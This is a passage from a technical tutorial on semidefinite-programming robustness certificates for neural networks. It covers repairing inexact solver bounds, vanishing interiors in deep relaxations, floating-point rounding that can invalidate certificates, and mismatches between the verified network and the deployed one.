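y ≤ d + δR/2.

The repair adds a true constraint, R − ‖s‖² ≥ 0, with multiplier δ. This changes the matrix to M − δI, which has no positive eigenvalue, and raises the bound by δR/2.

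A single neuron z = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1] is enough to check this by hand. Its true maximum is 1. With the multiplier ½ on the box constraint and 1 on the ReLU equality, the matrix for (x, z, 1) has rows

(−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1), (0, 1, 1 − 2d).

At d = 1 the quadratic form is −(x − z)² − (z − 1)², so the proof is exact. Suppose the solver instead stops at d = 0.99, which is a false bound. The corner entry is then −0.98 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.00674. Since x² and z² are at most 1, R = 3, and the repaired bound is 0.99 + 0.00674 × 3/2 = 1.0001, which is valid and only slightly loose.

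The correction grows with the size of the network. For a network with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and 1,000 hidden neurons with outputs of at most 2, R = 784 + 4,000 + 1 = 4,785. An eigenvalue of 10⁻⁵ then gives a correction of 0.024, which is enough to prevent an input with a small margin from being certified. Dathathri and colleagues shift and scale every value to lie in [−1, 1], which reduces R to 1,785 in this example. Scaling also changes the matrix, so δ must be recomputed.

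An underestimate of δ makes the repair unsound, and the fast iterative methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use one of them, the Lanczos method, only to choose their steps. For the bound that they report, they compute a full eigendecomposition, which took five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos estimate. A full decomposition still contains rounding error, so a strict proof needs an upper bound on δ:

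- Row sums, which affine-image SDP-CROWN also uses, give one with very little work. For the one-neuron matrix the largest is −0.98 + 1 = 0.02, so δ ≤ 0.02 and the bound is 1.02.
- Elimination gives a tighter one. Choose a number t slightly above the estimate and eliminate the variables of tI − M one by one. If every pivot is positive, then δ < t. With t = 0.007 the pivots are 1.007, 1.014 and 0.0008, and the bound is 1.0005.

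For a large matrix, a program can compute a triangular factor L in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, bound the error matrix tI − M − LLᵀ by its largest absolute row sum, rounding upwards, and add that bound to t to get a safe δ. The program can instead use Gram iteration, which bounds matrix norms from above. It chooses t so that M + tI has no negative eigenvalues, bounds the norm of that matrix, and subtracts t to get δ. Relative error in the norm scales with t as well, so a large shift makes δ less precise.

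### When a deep network leaves no interior

On deep networks, the solver often returns no multipliers to repair. An interior-point solver moves through lifted matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive, and a program that has such a matrix is called strictly feasible. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* shows that the set of these matrices shrinks rapidly as layers are added.

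A single hidden neuron can force the smallest eigenvalue of P close to zero. If the neuron's output z lies between 0 and u, its constraint is P[z²] ≤ uP[z]. Because P is semidefinite, P[z]² ≤ P[z²], and together these inequalities give P[z²] ≤ u². The smallest eigenvalue of P never exceeds its smallest diagonal entry, and P[z²] is a diagonal entry, so one neuron with u = 0.001 limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most a millionth. If u = 0, the eigenvalue is 0 and there is no interior. The paper proves a similar upper bound that depends on the length of each neuron's weight vector, so one neuron with very small weights also forces the eigenvalue close to zero. Each added layer brings more neurons that could impose a low bound.

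Without an interior, the best multipliers may not exist. Suppose a neuron has the constraint z² ≤ 0, and we want to prove that z ≤ d. With multiplier κ, this requires 2(z − d) − κz² ≤ 0 for every z, so the smallest possible d is 1/(2κ). A multiplier of 500 gives a bound of 0.001 and a multiplier of 50,000 gives 0.00001, but no finite multiplier gives 0. In the solver, the multipliers keep growing and the gap between the two programs' values does not close.

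The paper measures the interior of the feasible set by computing the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can take. The networks had 20 neurons per layer and took 5 × 5 pixel MNIST images as input, and the solver used 512-bit numbers. The average value fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished on only 18% of the problems, and the average was −4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The negative sign is numerical error, because every real state of the network gives a feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the true value cannot be negative.

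These results don't show whether the interior is empty or only extremely thin. The experiments had deleted every neuron with u = 0, and the ceilings for the other neurons are positive. The difference hardly matters for a solver in double precision, which resolves about 16 digits.

The paper tests five remedies: dropping the limits on hidden neurons, allowing an error of 0.01 in each ReLU equality, relaxing the ReLU using a leaky ReLU, rescaling the matrix, and rescaling the weights. The table gives the share of problems solved, with full-size MNIST images and 50 problems per depth. A problem counts as solved if the two programs' values agree to within 10⁻⁶, whether or not the image was certified.

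| Layers | Plain program | LayerSDP | No hidden limits | Tolerance | Leaky ReLU | Either rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Across all depths, the plain program failed on 144 of 350 problems, or 41%. Dropping the hidden limits solved 127 of those, or 88%. The tolerance loosens the relaxation more, since at v = 0 it lets a neuron output 0.1 instead of 0.

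The paper concludes that the hidden limits do harm and bring little benefit. This conflicts with Raghunathan and colleagues' finding that their program certified few inputs without such limits. The paper compares tightness only on problems that every method solved, so the comparison includes at most one network-image pair with a ten-layer network and none with a deeper one. It also reports average gaps rather than the number of images certified. A cautious approach would be to keep the limits and drop them only when the solver fails, and the resulting proof would be valid either way.

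Facial reduction, a more general remedy from optimisation research, rewrites the problem in a smaller space where an interior exists. Deleting a neuron that always outputs 0 is the simplest case. The paper did not test the general method because that method requires solving further semidefinite programs, which may have the same numerical problems.

### Rounding in the network

Even with exact multipliers, the certificate applies to a network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks round after almost every operation, so their results depend on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

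Researchers have exploited the gap between real-number and floating-point arithmetic to obtain wrong verdicts. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and built networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on networks designed to behave differently when the precision or the order of summation changes. Every set-up missed at least two of the planted behaviours. None of the eight was a semidefinite verifier, but semidefinite proofs also concern the real-number network, so they have the same gap.

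A certificate computed in exact arithmetic can still be false for a network that runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 10⁻⁶ or less, and none for test images at the standard radii. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger while barely changing accuracy. At the standard radii, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of them on CIFAR-10. Rounding is therefore a minor risk for normally trained networks in single precision, but a serious one when the weights come from someone who wants a false certificate.

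To guard against rounding errors, Murray bounds how far they can move the margin anywhere in the perturbation set. If D bounds the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β. Here α is slightly more than the norm of the weight matrix, and β is the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the values passing through. A layer with 784 inputs in single precision has a relative error of at most about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the matrix of absolute weights has norm 5 and the inputs have norm 10, then β is about 0.0023. With inputs of norm one million, β would be about 234, which is more than any ordinary margin. In half precision, the relative error bound for such a layer is 47%.

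Murray's check compares a measured margin with a Lipschitz bound, so it has to subtract the rounding allowance twice, once at the original input and once at the perturbed one. A semidefinite bound requires subtracting only one allowance, E, because it already covers the exact margin at every permitted input. If the proven lower bound exceeds E, the margin computed with rounding is positive at all of those inputs.

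The allowance holds for any order of summation, which interval arithmetic along one fixed order does not guarantee. It assumes standard rounding at a known precision and activations that add no rounding error, so it covers ReLU but not tanh or sigmoid. It also requires a check that no value overflows. Murray reports that the allowance reduces verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Running the network in double precision as well and measuring how far the two runs differ removes most of the loss there.

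### The network that actually runs

A certificate can also be correct for a network that differs from the deployed one, often because of preprocessing. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the software divides them by 0.25 before the first layer. A perturbation of 0.1 in the pixels becomes 0.4 after scaling, so a verifier that applies ε = 0.1 to the scaled values covers pixel changes of only 0.025. Including the scaling in the verified network as a first linear layer avoids this mistake.

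Converting the network to another format can cause other mismatches. The converted copy may pad image edges differently or round weights to fewer bits, and the deployed version may still compute its normalisation statistics from the current batch. These mismatches can be detected by running the same inputs through the verifier's copy and the deployed network and comparing the scores. If the scores differ by more than the rounding allowance, the two networks compute different functions.

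The comparison has to run on the deployed hardware and software, with the deployed batch size. One of Szász and colleagues' networks classified 0.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, and 98.11% when the same processor and software handled them in batches of ten. They note that if the deployed network performs its operations in a fixed order, bound propagation is sound for that network when it uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding rule. They also mention the option of fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within a known limit.
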